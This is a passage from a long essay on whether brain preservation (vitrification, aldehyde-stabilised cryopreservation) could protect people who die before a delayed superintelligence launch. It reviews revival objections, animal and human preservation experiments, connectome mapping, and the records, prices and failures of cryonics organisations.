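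Story doesn't estimate how likely such outcomes are, and says that nobody has yet shown them to be rare. Today's preservation organisations care about the people they store, but others may be in charge by the time revival is possible. In *You Only Live Twice*, Yudkowsky replies that signing up takes only a little hope in the future, and that life in the Middle Ages was worse than it is now. A society that took the trouble to revive people might well have good intentions toward them, though nothing in history guarantees it.

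### Waking up changed

Story's other objection applies even if the future is pleasant. He draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's account of transformative experiences, which teach people something they could not have known beforehand and change what they want. Having a first child is the usual example, and living in the distant future would probably be another. Someone from 400 BCE could not have judged whether life in the United States today would be good for them, even if they would have enjoyed it. Story argues that we likewise aren't entitled to assume that revival would benefit us.

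People do choose to have children, though, and few would call them irrational for it. Story accepts that someone could reasonably choose revival out of curiosity about the future, which ethnographers report is a common motive among cryonics customers. But he says this is a different reason from the one in the standard argument.

A dying person's choice also differs from a prospective parent's because they are comparing an unknown life with no life, rather than with one they already know. They only need to judge whether the unknown life would probably be better than none. They would still be guessing, but some evidence suggests that people underestimate how good lives unlike their own are. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year for excellent health. The people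 who made decisions for them had expected them to give up more.

Story's objection also depends on the future being distant. Someone who died three years before a successful launch could wake to a familiar language and people they knew. Superintelligence might change the world more in those three years than the previous century did, but everyone else would have to adjust too.

The length of the delay matters just as much for family and friends. Shaw answers the fear of loneliness by saying that relatives might be preserved too, that a revived person could make new friends, and that a friendless life may be better than none. These answers are meant for someone who wakes after centuries. At the death rate used in the launch model, about 92 per cent of a person's contemporaries would still be alive after 3.2 years, but only 47 per cent after 30 years. Most people would therefore lose a few years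 with their families if the delay were short, but could lose their whole generation if it were long.

Other losses depend less on time. The law treats preserved people as dead, so their heirs may have spent the estate and their spouses may have remarried. Shaw adds that revived people might have no money or useful skills, and that an insurance company might want its payment back.

### The same doubts about living on

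Some of these objections apply to long life in general. Shaw makes this point about boredom, since if revived people could live forever, so could everyone else. It is also true of what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that life much beyond 70 adds little value. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people tire of old age because of illness and loneliness rather than the number of years. Anyone who accepts it as a reason against revival must also see less value in the centuries of life that superintelligence is supposed to provide.

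A doubt that applies to everyone alive after the launch doesn't change q, but it lowers the value of life after the launch, which makes waiting more attractive in the launch model. If each year after launch counts for half as much as a year now, the best delay without any preservation rises from eight months to just under a year. So a person who dismisses revival because they can't imagine enjoying the far future also weakens their case for hurrying.

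A very long life could transform a person, as revival could. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that even a small chance of anti-ageing treatment and uploading could make the far future the main influence on a person's expected well-being. Most of the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model are similarly remote. Someone who lived through them might keep few of their present memories or goals. If that loss makes a revived person a stranger, it should also make the survivor a stranger 800 years from now. But the survivor would change gradually, with time to adapt and perhaps to turn back, while a revived person would change all at once.

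The fear of a bad revival also overlaps with a fear about AGI itself. A future in which powerful companies trap uploaded minds would be dangerous even for people who had never died. Preserved people are more exposed, because they can't object to the terms of their revival. But someone who expects the world after AGI to treat everyone else well needs a reason to think it would treat preserved people badly.

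Someone who thinks they are their brain can consistently reject revival by emulation and still look forward to what AGI might bring, because Bostrom's case for speed requires only that medicine keep living bodies young. Rejecting such revival is harder for someone who hopes to upload their own mind after AGI. They could say that replacing a living brain piece by piece preserves a person and scanning a dead one does not, and some philosophers do think the speed of replacement matters. Unless they draw a distinction like this, they are counting on the same procedure that they say would not save anyone in storage.

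## How well brains can be preserved and read in the laboratory

All these arguments assume that something of the person remains to repair or scan. Whether anything does depends on the preservation methods available when the person dies, and most of the evidence about those methods comes from animal experiments.

### Freezing and vitrification

Cold preserves tissue by slowing chemical reactions. Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze* gives the rule of thumb that reaction rates halve with every 10°C drop. In liquid nitrogen, at −196°C, decay practically stops. It is difficult to get a brain that cold without forming ice, which grows between the cells, draws water out of them and crushes them.

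In *Decompacting Identity*, the cryonics researcher who writes as mdarwin describes a 1982–83 experiment on ice damage in cats. The cats went without circulation for half an hour while warm and then for about a day on ice. The team then pumped in glycerol, an early antifreeze, and froze them. After thawing, parts of the cortex were torn but still had recognisable synapses, the junctions where nerve cells pass signals to each other. Other parts looked as if they had been through a blender. Some of this damage may have come from handling, because the frozen bodies had cracked and the team had to slice the tissue before fixing it.

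Vitrification avoids ice by replacing much of the brain's water with antifreeze. As the mixture cools, it thickens so much that its molecules stop moving before they can form crystals.

Vitrification dehydrates the brain. The lining of the brain's blood vessels, the blood–brain barrier, lets water through much faster than antifreeze. M22, one of the main vitrification solutions, has an osmotic concentration about 100 times that of blood plasma, so it pulls water out of the brain faster than the antifreeze can get in. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a close reading of recent vitrification research by an advocate of fixation, reports that the brain can lose half its weight or more and that practitioners take the shrinkage as a sign that the procedure went well. The tissue is so compressed that researchers struggle to tell one nerve fibre from the next under an electron microscope. It is therefore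 unclear whether the connections are all still there or the compression is hiding broken membranes.

Greg Fahy and colleagues at the company 21st Century Medicine tried to find out which in *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification*, a January 2026 preprint. They pumped M22 through rabbit brains for an hour, vitrified and rewarmed the brains, then fixed them with the antifreeze still inside. They found no ice damage and could identify synapses, but the shrinkage obscured finer detail.

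In other rabbits, the team washed out part of the antifreeze, M22, before fixing the brain, to see whether the tissue would expand again. With the antifreeze reduced to 5 molar, the tissue was still quite shrunken. At 3 molar the cells looked much more normal. At 1 molar the synapses looked good, but some nerve cells had burst, which the team attributed to osmotic injury during the washing. They reported that a gentler method prevents the bursting even when they remove all the M22, but the preprint cites only unpublished work for this.

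Fahy's team also examined samples from the brain of a 73-year-old man with terminal cancer. His brain had been short of oxygen for two days before he died, and the team's antifreeze was introduced three hours after his death. The samples were then stored in liquid nitrogen for four years. When the team partly reversed the shrinkage, the nerve cells regained their usual shapes. This is encouraging given the brain's condition before preservation, but the team examined the re-expanded human tissue only with a light microscope, which can't show whether the connections are intact.

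Fahy and colleagues conclude that vitrified brains keep most of their fine structure. Their images are good evidence that the cells and synapses are still there, but they do not yet show that anyone could trace a nerve fibre from one synapse to the next, which mapping the brain requires.

### Bringing tissue back to life

Vitrification is attractive because the tissue might work again after rewarming. In *Cryopreservation of rat hippocampal slices by vitrification* (2006), Pichugin and colleagues reported that rewarmed slices of rat brain restored their balance of potassium and sodium to between 91 and 108 per cent of normal, which only living cells can do. The study did not establish whether the cells could still communicate.

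*Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdaş and colleagues, 2026) showed that slices of adult mouse hippocampus can recover function after cryopreservation. The team cut slices a third of a millimetre thick from the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. They soaked the slices in increasingly strong antifreeze, up to 59 per cent, and cooled them at about 130°C per second. After storing the slices for ten minutes to a week, they rewarmed them almost as fast and washed the antifreeze out in stages.

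The revived tissue consumed about a quarter less oxygen than fresh tissue. Slices given the antifreeze but never cooled below −10°C showed nearly the same drop, so the chemicals seem to have caused most of it. Signals still crossed the synapses, and the slices showed long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after intense stimulation, which neuroscientists widely regard as a basis of learning. An hour after stimulation, responses were at 138 per cent of their starting level in vitrified slices and 158 per cent in fresh ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with seven slices in one group and eight in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a real one.

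Whole mouse brains were harder to preserve. When the team raised the antifreeze concentration gradually, the brains shrank to 45 per cent of normal weight and never responded to stimulation. Alternating full-strength antifreeze with a solution without any kept them at about 70 per cent. The researchers stored these brains at −140°C for up to eight days. Only one attempt in three produced tissue they could test, but that tissue showed normal long-term potentiation.

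No mouse woke up in this experiment; the researchers removed part of each skull before cooling, and after rewarming they sliced the brain and tested the slices, which deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours even without freezing. German and colleagues warn that their results do not carry over directly to large organs, because their method of cooling and rewarming is already close to its size limit. They also used healthy laboratory mice, so we can learn little from the results about brains damaged by illness and a slow death.

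The experiment showed that synapses could still undergo the kind of change thought to underlie learning after being vitrified, but it did not test whether they retained anything the mouse had learned before. It also suggests that dehydration could be a problem, since mouse brains recovered from losing 30 per cent of their weight but not 55 per cent, and ordinary vitrification commonly removes half. A brain that has shrunk that much may keep its structure but be unable to function when rewarmed, in which case reviving it would also require repair.

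More direct evidence about memory comes from nematode worms, which are far simpler animals. Fight Aging!'s *21st Century Medicine Wins the Small Mammal Brain Preservation Prize* (2016) cites a 2015 study in which the worms kept a memory through vitrification. If other laboratories can repeat the result, vitrification does not necessarily erase memory. But it is weak evidence that memory could survive vitrification in a human brain, because a nematode is so small that antifreeze can soak right through it and it cools almost at once.

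### Fixing the brain first

Fixation preserves the brain's structure but kills the tissue, because the chemical bonds that stop decay also stop the cells from working. Revival would therefore need emulation or molecular repair.

Aurelia Song developed aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation (ASC), which combines fixation with cold, at 21st Century Medicine before founding the preservation company Nectome. In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (2026), she explains that neuroscientists could fix a brain almost instantly but had no plan for keeping it intact for a century, while cryonicists could store a brain indefinitely but damaged it when they put the antifreeze in.

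In the original procedure, the team fixed the brain with glutaraldehyde and then pumped in rising concentrations of the antifreeze ethylene glycol over several hours, according to IBTimes UK's report on the 2015 paper, *Cryogenically frozen rabbit brain returned 'near-perfectly' from preservation*. They then cooled the brain to −135°C. Because fixed tissue doesn't decay, the team could add the antifreeze slowly and avoid most of the shrinkage. But going slowly wasn't enough to get the antifreeze past the blood–brain barrier, which Song says was the hardest problem. Once she had solved it for rabbits, she adapted the method to pigs in a day.

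The Brain Preservation Foundation, which the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth started in 2010, had offered $100,000 for a method of preserving a brain in a state that would very likely last at least 100 years. The brain's connectome also had to be traceable, meaning that someone could follow the nerve fibres through microscope images and work out which cells each synapse joins. The Foundation announced in *Newly invented Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation procedure wins Brain Preservation Prize* that Song's team had won the small-mammal prize with a rabbit brain. The team later won the large-mammal prize with a pig brain.

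The Foundation checked the work more strictly than a journal normally would. Hayworth spent three days in the laboratory and sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers when he was not watching them. According to the Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*, he saw the pig brain come out of storage as a solid block, looked for ice damage as the team cut it up, and found none. He then took thin sections away and scanned a more or less randomly chosen spot in each of four, using a microscope that repeatedly shaves off a very thin layer and photographs the new surface to build a three-dimensional image.

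The synapses looked as good as those in other glutaraldehyde-fixed brains used for mapping, and the fibres appeared traceable. The main flaws were small clumps of fatty molecules inside cells, a known side effect of fixation that did not seem to interfere with tracing. Hayworth and a second judge, the Princeton neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, followed nerve fibres through the images before awarding the prize.

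This is strong evidence that ASC can preserve a large brain's wiring under ideal conditions, though the judges could examine very little of it. The four most detailed scans that the Foundation released for the pig cover about 22,000 cubic micrometres in total, much less than the volume of a grain of fine sand. Choosing the spots at random makes it unlikely that they were all exceptionally good, but it can't rule out pockets elsewhere that the fixative never reached. The samples therefore can't support Song's description of the brains as having "every synapse intact".

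### The minutes after death

The prize-winning procedure began while the animals were alive and unconscious, so pumps could take over from the heart without interrupting blood flow. The law does not allow this for people, so a team has to wait until a doctor declares death, and by then the circulation has stopped. Blood clumps in the small vessels, the cells lining them swell, and the fixative may no longer get through.

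Song spent nine years adapting ASC to these conditions. Nectome's preprint *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* (2026) describes the resulting procedure, tested on pigs because their hearts, blood vessels and brains resemble ours. The new procedure adds a blood thinner and very fast surgery, which Song has completed on a pig in four and a half minutes. The team washes out the blood, fixes the brain and then adds antifreeze. The preprint reports that whole brains preserved this way are traceable, and that the washout must start within about 14 minutes after the heart stops.

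That limit rests on very few animals. In *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?*, Kalfus, Ward and colleagues (2026) trace it to one pig that the team preserved well after 13.8 minutes and two failures, after 18.3 and 22.8 minutes. Nectome's researchers attributed the failures to the delay. A critic on LessWrong counted five pigs in the study and said the first two had failed because of badly placed tubes. The critic also thought the conclusions were too strong for such a small sample from a company with a product to sell. If these were the same two pigs, they are weak evidence about timing, since a misplaced tube could ruin a brain at any delay.

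Experiments on rats, from which Song concluded that the limit was 12 minutes, give the figure some support. But Kalfus and colleagues found no consistent cut-off when they reviewed 60 studies of how well fluid flows through the brain after its circulation has stopped, although flow clearly got worse with time. After 15 minutes, a carbon dye could reach between about 5 and 90 per cent of the brain, depending on the experiment.

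Much of that variation came from differences in method, some of which suggest ways to lengthen the window. In one rabbit study, low pressure refilled 95 per cent of the brain after a five-minute interruption, but complete refilling took over 50 mmHg after ten minutes and over 100 after thirty. In another, giving rabbits a concentrated sugar solution before a 15-minute interruption cut the unfilled area from 51 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Cooling the animal beforehand also helped. All four of the review's authors work for preservation organisations, two of them for Nectome, although they say these organisations disagree about how long the window is.

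Getting fluid into a brain also doesn't guarantee that its wiring stays readable. The review notes that brain banks have pushed fixative through at least part of the brain in some donors several days after death. Song reached one man, who had donated his body to research, within 90 minutes of his death. She calls the result the best-preserved whole human brain she has seen, but parts of it received no fixative. Hayworth looked at images from one of the better parts and judged that even there the wiring could not be traced.

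ASC therefore suits deaths that happen at a known time with a surgical team present, which is why Nectome plans to work with people who choose a medically assisted death. Someone who collapses at home would almost certainly not be reached in time. If preservation requires this kind of timing, then no matter how good the chemistry is, very few of the 170,000 people who die each day could be preserved.

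### How long a fixed brain lasts

Preserved people might have to wait decades for a safe launch, so it also matters how long their brains last in storage. Nectome proposes to store brains at around −35°C, which is cheaper than using liquid nitrogen. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) reports the company's estimate that key molecules would degrade by as little as 0.1 per cent in roughly 6,000 years at that temperature. The estimate is based on chemical theory, and nobody has tested it over anything like that period.

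Song carried out one short test in front of a potential backer, Andrew Critch of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. She gave a rat a blood thinner and a simulated assisted death, waited five minutes after its heart stopped, and spent nine hours preserving it. She then kept half the brain at −32°C and the other half in an oven at 60°C overnight, because heat speeds up decay. Critch used a random number generator to choose slices and sent them to a microscopy laboratory at Berkeley. After consulting several neuroscientists, he judged both halves traceable and nearly identical in quality, and recommended a $550,000 investment in Nectome.

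The oven test shows that fixed tissue is tough. But by the rule that reaction rates halve with every 10°C of cooling, twelve hours at 60°C corresponds to only about a year at −35°C. Under the launch model, the recommended wait for people with 90 per cent protection is 30 years, far longer than the test covered.

Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* that fixed tissue stored in liquid can keep its form for many decades, while some of its molecules gradually stop reacting with the antibodies researchers use to find them. They therefore developed a way to store whole fixed brains below freezing. Slow chemical change may not matter if memories depend only on which cells connect, but it could matter if they also depend on the exact state of the proteins at each synapse.

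### Mapping the wiring

Emulating a preserved brain would first require its connectome, the map of connections between its nerve cells. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images to map the fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Researchers have worked with small pieces of mammal brains. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about half a billion synapses.

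According to Nectome's preprint, the human brain has 60 to 100 billion nerve cells and hundreds of trillions of synapses. It has at least 400,000 times as many nerve cells as the fly's. If the number of images grew in proportion to the number of cells, mapping one person's brain would take around ten trillion images, and probably more, because human nerve cells are larger.

Preservation can work even if nobody can read a whole brain today, because the brain can stay in storage until someone can, and superintelligence might automate the whole job. Present limits still matter because nobody can check a whole preserved brain before relying on the method. Researchers can only examine small samples and assume that the rest is similar.

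A complete map of which cells connect would still leave out the strength of each connection and the way each cell responds, which an emulation also needs. That information would have to come from the size and shape of the synapses, from their molecules, or from experiments on living tissue. A convincing test would be to read a memory from a fixed brain. Researchers could train some mice to fear one sound and others to fear a different one, fix their brains, and ask a second team to work out from the structure alone which sound each mouse had learned to fear. Neither the prize judges nor Nectome attempted anything like this. They showed that the structures in which most neuroscientists think memories are stored had been preserved, which is a good reason for hope but doesn't test whether memories are stored there.

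### The disputed fly upload

In 2026 the company Eon announced a simulated fruit fly that many people online took to be the first upload of an animal. The simulation combined the fly connectome with a simple model of each nerve cell, known as "leaky integrate-and-fire". In this model, a cell adds up incoming signals, gradually loses the total, and fires if the total passes a threshold. The simulated brain was attached to a virtual body that walked.

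Critics on LessWrong objected that the walking did not come from the brain model. A team at the Swiss university EPFL had already used observations of real flies to build a controller that could make the virtual body walk without a brain model. The critics also pointed out that the model omitted the measured strength of the fly's synapses and how they change over time. Song, who co-founded Eon and advises it, called the simulation a "partial upload" and blamed the confusion on the usual hype around new science, but she still thought the result was impressive.

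The critics are right that the walking is no evidence that the brain model works if the body moves in the same way without the brain. To test the model, researchers would need to compare the activity it predicts in particular cells with recordings from living flies.

Even a simulation that passed such a test would not show whether an emulation can preserve what makes one individual different from another. All flies walk and feed in much the same way, so a model could reproduce those behaviors from wiring that all flies share. A person in storage hopes to keep what is different about them, such as the memory of a particular wedding or a way of telling jokes. An emulation that only behaved like a typical human being would be a remarkable achievement, but it would not give them that.

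### What superintelligence could and could not recover

These experiments help to test Zeleznikow-Johnston's charge that it is inconsistent to expect AI to master biology but dismiss preservation. The charge holds up well for a brain that received fixative within minutes. Reviving a fixed brain is a harder problem than curing ageing, which AI might do without knowing how memories are stored, just as doctors already keep brains healthy without knowing this. Revival requires either working out which details carry the person or reproducing all of them. But a superintelligence should be good at this kind of problem, and it would have a complete specimen to study for as long as it needed. The remaining doubts are about whether fixation keeps everything that matters, and whether an emulation would be the same person.

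For other brains, the argument depends on how much information survived. In *Reading the Unreadable*, Carrie Radomski (2026) optimistically compares them to the Herculaneum scrolls, which the eruption of Vesuvius turned to charcoal. Unrolling the scrolls would have destroyed them, but researchers used powerful X-rays and machine learning to find the ink inside. Radomski argues that brains are very redundant too. Nerve fibres follow predictable routes and synapses don't form in arbitrary patterns, so a future reader could infer missing parts from what remains.

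mdarwin replies that the scrolls had changed their material but kept their structure. A better comparison for many stored brains, in this view, is a scroll that earlier scholars had already torn apart, because "stirred ashes no longer contain the information required for reconstruction". No amount of intelligence helps if two different original brains would have left the same debris.

Redundancy is only a partial answer to this. If a fibre has snapped and its ends lie close together, knowledge of how fibres grow may be enough to match them. But general knowledge about brains can only restore what brains have in common. If a memory depended on the strengths of a few thousand synapses and those synapses have dissolved, the most likely reconstruction is an average brain in which that memory never formed. A superintelligence might use this method, perhaps with help from letters and videos, to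 produce a convincing person without recovering the one who died.

Even for someone certain that a successful superintelligence could revive anyone whose information survived, the protection level q can be no higher than the chance that the information survives. If they put that chance at 50 per cent when fixation starts within minutes and 10 per cent when a team arrives hours later, those are the upper limits on q. In the earlier example with a 20 per cent initial risk, their best delay would be 7.4 years in the first case and 1.6 years in the second.

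Preservation is hardest to judge in vitrified brains, because shrinkage can hide information without destroying it. Images of brains frozen with glycerol suggest that ice may stretch some connections without cutting them. But mdarwin, who has worked in the field for decades, cautions that "cryonics flourishes where data does not exist", and that people tend to be optimistic when data is missing.

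Researchers could narrow this gap without waiting for superintelligence. They could try expansion microscopy, embedding fixed tissue in a gel and swelling it to between 4 and 15 times its original width, which might separate fibres that dehydration has pressed together. Song has also suggested an experiment using mice in which a few scattered nerve cells glow. A team would preserve the brains after various delays and trace the fibres in images with the glow removed. Comparing the tracing with the glowing cells would show how often the team had followed the wrong fibre. Song had not yet run the experiment when she proposed it, and said it would be harder to do well than it sounds.

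## What the records of preservation organisations show

Laboratory teams can choose when an animal dies and prepare for it. The organisations that preserve people are small, and most of their members die at unplanned times. Judging by their records, they preserve far fewer people, and preserve them less well, than the experiments alone would suggest.

### People in storage and people signed up

Two American non-profits hold most of the people in storage. Alcor, in Arizona, had 252 "patients", as the field calls them, at the time of the essay *A Mathematical Model of Alcor's Economic Survival*. The Cryonics Institute (2024), in Michigan, reported 264 on 1 December 2024. Tomorrow Bio, a Berlin company that started in 2020 and stores people in Switzerland, had 20, according to a table that CryoComparisons had put online by April 2026. Williams (2026), in *Over 30 people paid 200 thousand euros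 each to be hibernated*, gives a higher number but may be counting customers who are still alive. Sparks Brain Preservation, an Oregon non-profit that preserves brains with chemicals, mentions "hundreds of cases" on its price page, *Services*, though these may include brains donated for research.

Without Sparks, these figures add up to about 540 people, and smaller organisations elsewhere would add some more. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) also mentions several hundred people preserved worldwide and thousands more signed up.

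Sign-ups are harder to count because organisations mean different things by "member". Alcor counts only people who have completed their legal and financial arrangements. It had 1,397 members at the end of 2021 and has since passed 1,500, according to the Cryonics Society's *FutureNews*. The Cryonics Institute had 2,255 members in December 2024, but many may not have arranged payment. In 2008, according to the reference site Bionity, only 318 of its 710 members had funding and a contract. If the ratio is the same now, about 1,000 members have both. Tomorrow Bio told Fortune (2024) that it had around 700 paying members. In total, the three organisations therefore have between about 3,200 and 4,500 people signed up.

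The Cryonics Institute went from 85 patients at the start of 2008 to 264 nearly 17 years later, an average of about 11 a year. Tomorrow Bio had preserved only four people by the end of 2023. All the organisations together probably preserve a few dozen people a year. Even 60 a year would be only one in a million of the 60 million people who die each year. The 4,500 people who have signed up are a similar share of the world's population, about one in 1.8 million.

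If preservation worked for a quarter of the people who received it, q for the world would be about one in four million. In the earlier example with a 20 per cent initial risk, that much protection lengthens the best delay by about one minute. The preservation available today therefore gives someone who cares about all existing people almost no reason to accept a later launch. A person with a contract is in a better position, because their own protection depends on what happens when they die.

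### What happens when a member dies

The doctors' typical estimate of 25 per cent is probably too high for most members, because it was given for conditions that few members can count on. The survey question by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues described a patient with a healthy mind whom a team preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, and whose brain was then found to be intact down to the synapses.

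The preservation team has to learn that a member is dying, travel to the bedside and wait for a doctor to declare death. A blood thinner given before death would reduce clotting, but a doctor has to be willing to prescribe it for a purpose other than treatment. If the death is sudden, the body may lie at room temperature for hours before anyone arrives. A coroner may also order an autopsy, which can delay preservation and damage the brain.

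Even careful plans for a member's death can fail. Chapman, Cremeens and colleagues (2006), in *Alcor News*, describe a member with advanced melanoma who was due to fly by air ambulance to a hospice in Arizona. Her heart stopped at home in southern California a little more than twelve hours before the flight. One team member was there with equipment and immediately began a shortened version of the emergency procedure. Two more arrived soon afterwards, and the team had to take her to another site to wash out her blood. In its *FAQ*, Alcor advises members to move to the Phoenix area if they become terminally ill.

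Several members can also need help at once. In April 2026 Alcor was training more than thirty medical and emergency workers when three real cases overlapped, according to the Cryonics Society's *TODAY* (2026). One was Mike Perry, a writer who had been at Alcor for 37 years and was dying in a nearby hospital after a vehicle hit him. Alcor happened to have an unusual number of trained people in town that week, and its staff might otherwise have struggled to attend to all three cases.

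Many people have no professional team to call on. Of the 318 Cryonics Institute members with funding in 2008, only 42 had a contract with a company that would wait at their bedside and transport them. *The Brits Paying To Be Frozen After Death* (Rowlands, 2026) describes a dozen people gathering at a Sheffield hotel to practise preparing a body.

Relatives and officials can also interfere with preservation. According to Inside Science, Mary Robbins's children contested her contract with Alcor until a Colorado judge upheld it in 2011. In 2004 Michigan decided to license the Cryonics Institute as a cemetery, which stopped it from preparing bodies until the state reversed the decision eight years later.

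Alzheimer's disease and other dementias destroy nerve cells and synapses over many years before death, so even a perfect procedure would preserve only what was left.

Organisations have also had limited means of checking their own work. Alcor carried out its first in-house whole-body CT scan only recently, according to a newsletter quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Reinvigorated Alcor and Growth in Cryonics*. The scan shows where the antifreeze has reached, but not whether synapses are intact. Alcor's researchers have used the same scanner on pig kidneys. About 40 per cent of the kidneys vitrified very well, while the rest had small ice crystals in the part hardest to fill with antifreeze. The contents page of Alcor's *Cryonics magazine* (2024) introduces an interview with the admission that "in some important ways cryopreservations have not gotten better in decades".

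### Damage in human brains

*Expansion microscopy of banked brain tissue* (McKenzie, Keberle and colleagues, 2026) examined how delay after death affects brain tissue. The samples came from six people and two dogs whose brains had been fixed between 40 minutes and 91 hours after death. The researchers used the technique described earlier to expand the samples to between 15 and 18 times their original width. Synapses and empty spaces were visible in every brain. The spaces, probably where cells had swollen with fluid, were larger and more common after longer delays. An electron microscope showed similar spaces in matching samples, so the delay, rather than the expansion, probably caused them.

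The team then tried to trace the wiring in the brain of a 78-year-old man, which technicians had fixed 4.25 hours after his death. They chose 50 synapses at random and tried to follow the fibre on each side through a block of tissue five or six micrometres deep, which is less than the width of a red blood cell. They could follow only one fibre in 100 all the way through with expansion microscopy, and six in 100 with an electron microscope. The average trace covered about one micrometre.

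These figures may exaggerate the damage, because they come from a single donor and the tracers also stopped when a fibre left the block or joined a larger branch. Some fibres may have been present but too faint to see. The team had better results with one of the dog brains, which was fixed 90 minutes after death, although they examined much less of its tissue. But mapping a connectome requires following fibres that are often thousands of times longer than these traces, so the result is a bad sign for people whom a team reaches only several hours after death.

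Sparks Brain Preservation is more hopeful. It says its research suggests that structural preservation could be good enough up to 24 to 48 hours after death, especially if the body is kept cool, but that the science is unsettled and results vary for unknown reasons. The tracing study doesn't prove Sparks wrong, because future researchers might reconnect broken fibres using clues that a microscope image doesn't contain. McKenzie and colleagues propose one such clue. Nerve cells make different combinations of proteins called protocadherins, so a matching combination on both sides of a gap could identify the two ends of one fibre. The team found protocadherins in the 78-year-old's nerve fibres, but couldn't tell the different types apart with the stain they used. Telling them apart would be a large step towards making late preservation credible.

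A member can allow for this by giving good and bad cases different odds. Suppose a team reaches one member in five within minutes, and those members have a 25 per cent chance of revival, while the others have the 5 per cent that Hanson suggested. A member's protection level is then 9 per cent. In the example with a 20 per cent initial risk, their best delay is about 1.5 years, compared with 3.2 years if everyone had the 25 per cent chance.

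### Choosing the time of death

Medical aid in dying could prevent much of the delay. It lets a terminally ill person take prescribed drugs at a time they choose, so a preservation team can be in the room. Nectome plans to offer ASC this way in Oregon. According to Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026), the team would start once doctors confirm death. In Nectome's procedure, surgeons insert a tube about ten minutes after the heart stops. Participants would have to donate their brains and bodies for research.

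A planned death helps only if the preservation team is ready when it happens. Three of the six people in McKenzie and colleagues' study had used medical aid in dying, and technicians fixed their brains 4.25, 14 and 20 hours after death. These were brain-bank donations, and nobody was trying to meet Nectome's limit of about 14 minutes. Sparks also lists medical aid in dying at its own facility among its services.

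The Oregon route excludes most people who die, including many who don't die suddenly. Oregon's law requires patients to be adults with a prognosis of six months or less who can make their own medical decisions. People with dementia have usually lost that capacity by the time they are so close to death. Oregon accepts patients from other states and countries, but they must be well enough to travel and able to afford it. More places may become available as laws change. Illinois's law on medical aid in dying took effect in September 2026, according to the Associated Press' *She lived to see ‘Deb’s law’ take effect* (2026).

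Some patients would also have to die earlier, because waiting for a natural death risks a stroke, confusion or a sudden collapse that ruins the plan. In the launch model, a few lost weeks or months are negligible compared with 1,400 years, but the patient and family may value that time highly. A patient who expects a cure soon also has a reason to wait.

Nectome does not plan to offer an emergency service. Song advises people who already have a contract elsewhere to keep it in case they die unexpectedly, and to arrange for their life insurance to pay out early if they receive a terminal diagnosis. This seems sensible for anyone who can afford it, though someone preserved under the older contract after a sudden death would have worse odds of revival.

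Song expects Nectome to perform thousands of preservations a year within a few years. Even 6,000 a year would cover one in 10,000 deaths worldwide. If a quarter of those people could be revived, the best launch date for the world as a whole would move by less than two hours in the 20 per cent example.

In spring 2026 Nectome had not yet preserved a customer; the man whose brain Song preserved within 90 minutes had donated his body to research. In May, Hoodline reported that the company intended to invite terminally ill volunteers to Oregon within months. Nectome does not appear to have announced a first case since then.

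### What customers pay for

Prices vary widely, partly because they cover different things. These are the prices the organisations or press reports gave in 2026:

| Provider | Price | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Sparks, brain | $45,000 | Emergency response in the continental United States, fixation, storage in fluid, and cremation of the body |
| Sparks, whole body | $100,000 | The same response, with the body fixed and stored as well |
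| Cryonics Institute | From $28,000 | Whole-body cryonics for lifetime members |
| Tomorrow Bio | €200,000 | Whole-body cryonics, with storage in Switzerland |
| Nectome | $250,000, or $100,000 in advance sales | A scheduled preservation, with money set aside for storage |

Sparks Brain Preservation gives long-term members a 20 per cent discount, which lowers the price of preserving a brain to $36,000. Signing up is free, and customers can pay through life insurance or a will. Tomorrow Bio charges separately for membership, and its *Giveaway* valued a lifetime membership at €15,000 in November 2026.

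A low price may not include a team to reach the patient quickly, and that team could matter more than anything else on the bill. Anyone comparing the Cryonics Institute's price with Sparks's should therefore add the cost of standby and transport to the institute's $28,000.

### Early failures and the record since

The best-known storage failure came to light in 1979. The Cryonics Society of California, led by Robert Nelson, had been keeping people in an underground vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, Los Angeles. The society depended on relatives to keep paying for liquid nitrogen, and when the money ran out, nine bodies thawed and decomposed.

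James Bedford, a psychology professor and the first person Nelson's group froze, fared better. He entered storage on 12 January 1967, and his family kept responsibility for him until his son Norman transferred him to Alcor in September 1987, according to Alcor. He has been in storage for almost 60 years, but he is the only person frozen in the 1960s who is still preserved. His case shows that long storage is possible, but judging the odds from him alone would be a mistake.

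No comparable loss is known to have happened at Alcor, dating from 1972, or the Cryonics Institute, dating from 1976. That is reassuring, but a clean record over about 104 years of combined operation is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3 per cent a year. An organisation would have a 74 per cent chance of lasting 30 years if the annual failure rate were 1 per cent, but only a 40 per cent chance if it were 3 per cent. Even at the higher rate, it would have a 91 per cent chance of lasting through a three-year delay. The record also makes such organisations look safer than they are, because these two are the ones that survived.

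The equipment is simple. Walsroder Zeitung's *Ewiges Leben zum Preis eines Hauses* (2026) describes an Arizona hall full of steel cylinders that need no electricity, only a weekly top-up of liquid nitrogen. Storage at liquid nitrogen temperature can preserve some living tissue for decades. The Cryonics Society reports that a boy was born in Ohio from an embryo frozen for more than 30 years. However, an embryo is tiny and easy to cool evenly.

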